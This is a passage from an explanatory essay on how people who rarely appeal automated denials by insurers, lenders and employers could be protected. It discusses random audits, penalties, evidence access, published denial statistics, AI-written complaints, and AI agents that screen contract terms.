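The main regulator estimated that the system would need about $90 million and 340 staff a year once it was fully running, according to the California Department of Finance's *Bill Analysis* (2024). The department opposed the bill. In August 2024 a legislative committee held the bill back, and it didn't pass. The news site Capital & Main reported that an earlier version, which would have sent every denial straight to the independent reviewers, had also stalled over cost.

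The cost looks smaller when spread across insurance members. By the department's rule of thumb, each extra $1 million adds two cents to the charge on full-service health plans, presumably per member, so $90 million would add about $1.80. The department also worried that people would receive more treatment and that premiums would rise. But if a reviewer finds that a denied treatment was necessary and covered, the patient had already paid for it through her premium, and other members' premiums had been lower partly because she didn't get it.

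Nobody knows how many denials the reviewers would have overturned. According to the California Legislature's text of the bill, they had been overturning 79% of the youth mental health decisions they reviewed, but families had requested those reviews. If most of the denials that families had not challenged were correct, the state would have spent much of the money confirming them.

### Auditing decisions nobody contested

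A random audit costs much less than reviewing every file. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials worth $1,000 each that nobody appeals, and reviewing one file costs $200. Reviewing them all would cost $2 million, while reviewing a random sample of 500 would cost $100,000. If 65 of the 500 are wrong, the regulator can estimate that 13% of all 10,000 denials are wrong, give or take 3 percentage points, which is between about 1,000 and 1,600 denials.

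The regulator could then charge the insurer for the estimated total, not just the 65 mistakes it found. Even at the low end, the charge would be $1 million. The insurer would lose most of its gain from people's silence, without facing an enormous fine for any single mistake. But the charge wouldn't identify the other patients, so the regulator would also have to make the insurer review similar cases and pay those patients.

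Audits have found mistakes in decisions that patients might never have challenged. Only 13 of the 37 states in the HHS Office of Inspector General's study regularly reviewed a sample of Medicaid plans' denials. Several of those 13 states found that plans had wrongly denied care, including drug treatment, hospital stays and health screening for children. One audit found that unqualified staff had made final decisions without the medical director's review.

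An audit has to examine the decisions themselves. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published a review that found minor problems with how its insurance arm writes medical policies. Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review didn't look at how the company applies those policies. An insurer can have excellent rules and still wrongly deny care, for instance because its reviewers don't open the patient's file.

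### Penalties and repayments

Penalties that depend on appeals have to be very large when few people appeal. In the earlier insurance example, the penalty for the quiet half of customers would have to be about 54 times the claim. An insurer facing a $54,000 penalty over a $1,000 claim would fight every appeal as hard as it could, and might approve useless treatment to be safe. A smaller penalty can work if audits find mistakes without relying on patients to appeal.

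American employer health plans are far from either. The federal law that governs them, ERISA, gives patients what Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, calls "notoriously limited remedies". A patient who sues generally recovers the benefit she was owed and little more, so the penalty p in the insurance model is close to zero. Monahan was reviewing an article by Jennifer Oliva, who argues that these limits leave patients few ways to obtain coverage that an algorithm has wrongly refused.

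Automatic repayment is simplest when an organisation's own records show who lost money and how much. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings both ended in such refunds because the governments already had the names and amounts. But the refunds came years later, after a scandal, rather than through a working system of automatic compensation.

Repayment is less useful when a wrong decision stops something from happening. An insurer can later pay for a blood test a patient has already had, but it can't give her the month of rehabilitation she missed three years ago. For refusals made before treatment, an early check therefore protects patients better than later repayment.

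### Collective cases and access to evidence

A collective lawsuit can win money for people who have never heard of it, as the Robodebt class action did. But somebody has to prove that the system was wrong, and one person's letter of explanation may not be enough.

*Beyond Explanation*, Matthew Stewart's study of 168 legal cases over automated decisions, argues that people need access to evidence as well as an explanation. For instance, a loan applicant may learn that her debts are too high for her income, but from that explanation alone she can't check whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly or treated similar applicants the same way.

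Among the 120 cases that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access to evidence about the system (93%), but in only one of the 11 where they had none (9%). The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

These figures don't show that access would help most people win. Lawyers rarely take cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. Stewart's sorting adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the software, and people who can do that usually have better cases. He says the study can't establish cause and effect.

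The more useful finding for passive users is that government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups had access to the evidence in all 85 of their completed cases. In one, the US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination reached a $365,000 settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected applicants older than 55. The agency could compare every applicant's result, while a single rejected applicant would have seen only her own.

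Stewart proposes a right to test the software after a bad decision. In his invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring program that requires 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, she scores 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. She could run up to 50 such tests without hiring a lawyer or seeing the program's code.

This would give Maria much better evidence than a letter would. But it requires more of her than an ordinary appeal, because she would have to know about the right, ask for access within 30 days and work out what to test. Passive users would benefit mainly if unions or regulators ran the tests for them, or if one person's result forced the employer to fix the program for everyone.

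### Publishing the figures

Since March 2026, insurers in several US government programmes have had to publish how often they deny requests for care and how often they reverse those denials on appeal. They only have to give percentages, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

Counts of denials and appeals are more revealing than reversal rates alone. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* shows that under one Medicare contract, the insurer denied 2,461 non-urgent requests, received 152 appeals and reversed 147 of those denials. That is a reversal rate of 97%, but nobody appealed about 94% of the denials. The government has proposed to require insurers to report these counts. According to KFF, the proposal still wouldn't require separate figures for each type of care, and self-funded employer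 plans publish no such data.

Patients are unlikely to read these tables before choosing a plan, and even KFF had trouble finding some of them. Regulators can make better use of them. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers submit detailed data on each type of care, then banned them from requiring prior authorization for many services from in-network providers. The ban covers physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients, for which insurers had received many requests and approved most. It protects even patients who would never have appealed, because insurers can no longer wrongly refuse these services in advance.

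Other states are starting to collect similar information. Maryland now requires quarterly reports on denials and lets its insurance commissioner investigate large increases, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, and Washington requires annual reports on denials made with the help of AI. Such reports could have exposed the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care years before a Senate investigation did, if they had listed that care separately.

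Insurers have also promised to require fewer approvals. Dozens signed a voluntary pledge in June 2025, and by April 2026 the major ones said they had cut prior authorizations by 11%, according to Healthcare Dive. But Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*, report that less than a year after the pledge began, some insurers chose not to sign an update to it.

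Publicity can cost a company money directly. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) studied banks whose customers' complaints appeared in a public database run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. These banks lost uninsured deposits, the part of a balance above the government's guarantee, and responded by offering higher interest rates. The people who moved their money were therefore mostly large depositors, who could lose a lot if a bank failed. Their withdrawals could push a bank to treat customers who never complain better, but only on problems that someone else had complained about.

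### When AI writes the complaint

AI can now do much of the work of complaining. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints sent to the CFPB between 2015 and 2024. It estimates that using AI to write the complaint raised the chance of a favourable result by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2 points. The method is meant to separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. A simple comparison would have understated the benefit, because people who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use AI.

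Successful complaints to the CFPB have led to an average payout of $1,470, according to research described in Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database*. If every extra success from using AI had brought that much, AI would have been worth about $100 per complaint. The real figure is probably lower, because some successful complaints lead only to a corrected record.

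Good writing may matter less if companies also use AI to decide complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used AI to rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, education and income, and then had three AI systems decide them. Complaints in styles associated with older, better-educated and richer people won money more often, but by less than half a percentage point. Changing the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error, had an effect at least 49 times as large. Finding a relevant bank statement would therefore help a complainant with an AI assistant more than polishing the letter.

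Priest also found that, between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money. Some of the rewrites had accidentally altered a fact, but the inconsistency remained among those that passed a check. If a company allows second attempts, someone whose AI can reword and resend a complaint for free has another chance at a better decision than someone who accepts the first answer.

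Evidence on AI-written insurance appeals is harder to interpret. Hoffman reports that companies sell these appeal letters to patients for $40 or $50. A high success rate wouldn't show that the letters work, because many appeals succeed anyway. In New York, independent reviewers overturned denials in 46.7% of the 51,394 cases they closed between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. A fair test would randomly choose which patients get AI help and compare their results with those of the patients who don't.

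### When every letter looks serious

A well-written legal letter used to be a sign that its sender might well take the dispute further, because she had probably paid a lawyer or spent a weekend on it. Hoffman argues that companies will stop treating such letters as a sign of resolve once AI can write them for free.

Suppose 10% of a landlord's unhappy tenants would take a dispute to court. Before AI, 80% of those tenants sent a lawyerly letter, and so did 5% of the others. When the landlord received a letter, the chance that the tenant would sue was 64%. If settling cost him $400 and a court case $1,500, settling made sense whenever that chance was above about 27%, so he settled. Now suppose every unhappy tenant sends such a letter. The chance falls to 10%, and he ignores them all. Even the tenants who would sue no longer get a quick settlement.

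Hoffman expects companies to look instead for things harder to fake, such as a complaint to a regulator, a hired lawyer or a complete set of documents. The results from Shin and colleagues don't contradict this, because everyone in their study had already complained to a regulator, and their data end in 2024, when companies had had little time to adapt.

Companies can also use AI to reply. One doctor told PBS that he used ChatGPT to write long appeals so that insurers would have to spend time on them. In the insurance model, longer appeals raise h, the cost of handling an appeal, and make wrong denials less profitable. The tactic stops working once the insurer has software that can read the letter and draft an answer. Allstate already uses AI to write nearly all of its claims messages.

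If letters alone stop working, more depends on the regulators and courts that people threaten to use. The CFPB received about 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025 (CFPB, 2026). Only 0.03% of the 2025 complaints were still waiting for the bureau in early March 2026. But the bureau forwards most complaints to the companies, so the small backlog doesn't show that anybody considered them carefully.

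McKenna (2026), in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that three in five of those from 2025 matched another complaint word for word. These exact matches suggest templates rather than AI, since a chatbot usually words each letter differently. McKenna blames much of the flood of complaints on "credit washers", who dispute genuine debts to clean up a credit record.

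The flood of complaints can still hurt people with honest ones. In February 2026 the CFPB put warnings in front of its complaint form, shortly after the industry had asked for measures to reduce complaints about credit reports. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), people see the warnings before they complain about any financial product, including mortgages and debt collection. The warnings may deter someone who already doubts her right to complain, while a credit washer who files hundreds of copies of a complaint will probably click past them.

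Hoffman suggests funding regulators better and giving complaints a standard format, so that AI-written complaints help an agency spot a bad company instead of creating a backlog. This would also protect people who stay silent. If 300 of a landlord's tenants report the same unlawful deduction in a form that software can count, the regulator can investigate the landlord's other 5,000 deposits.

### Does AI help reach passive users?

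Some evidence suggests that AI helps people who have usually been at a disadvantage. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from January 2022 to August 2024. Complaints from areas with fewer college graduates were modestly more likely to show signs of AI writing, although use was higher in cities than in rural areas. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) suggests that AI could therefore be an equaliser.

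But everyone in the database had complained, so the figures can't show whether AI led people to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent, or only changed how existing complainers wrote. The figures also describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so the people who used AI in a less-educated area may themselves have been graduates. To test whether AI leads more people to object, researchers could offer an AI assistant to a random half of people who had just received a denial, then count how many in each half appealed.

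A tool that acts only on request can make an appeal easier, which should help a patient who knows a denial is wrong but can't face the paperwork. It doesn't help a worker who never notices that scheduling software has underpaid her. She needs a program that checks her payslip even when she doesn't suspect a mistake.

Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine something similar for contracts. A person would tell an AI agent once, in ordinary language, which uses of her data she objects to, and the agent would reject any terms that allowed them. In an earlier project, software trained on 50 consumer contracts detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses, so part of the job was feasible even before today's models.

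Refusing a term is only useful if the customer can still get the service. Pasquale and Carter therefore start from a proposal by Robin Bradley Kar and Xiaowei Yu, under which courts would not enforce small print that a company had never properly communicated. That rule alone would protect passive users, because those terms wouldn't bind them. When companies then asked for the same permissions in short, clear requests, the agent would deal with those requests for people who were still too busy to read them.

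Pasquale and Carter worry that companies would supply the agents that check their own terms. A large technology firm could offer a free agent that accepts most of what the firm wants, while its app store ranks stricter agents lower. Passive users would be the most likely to get the lenient agent, since they tend to keep whatever comes with the phone. A regulator could test the agents on sample contracts and ban deceptive ones, which would again protect people without requiring them to act.
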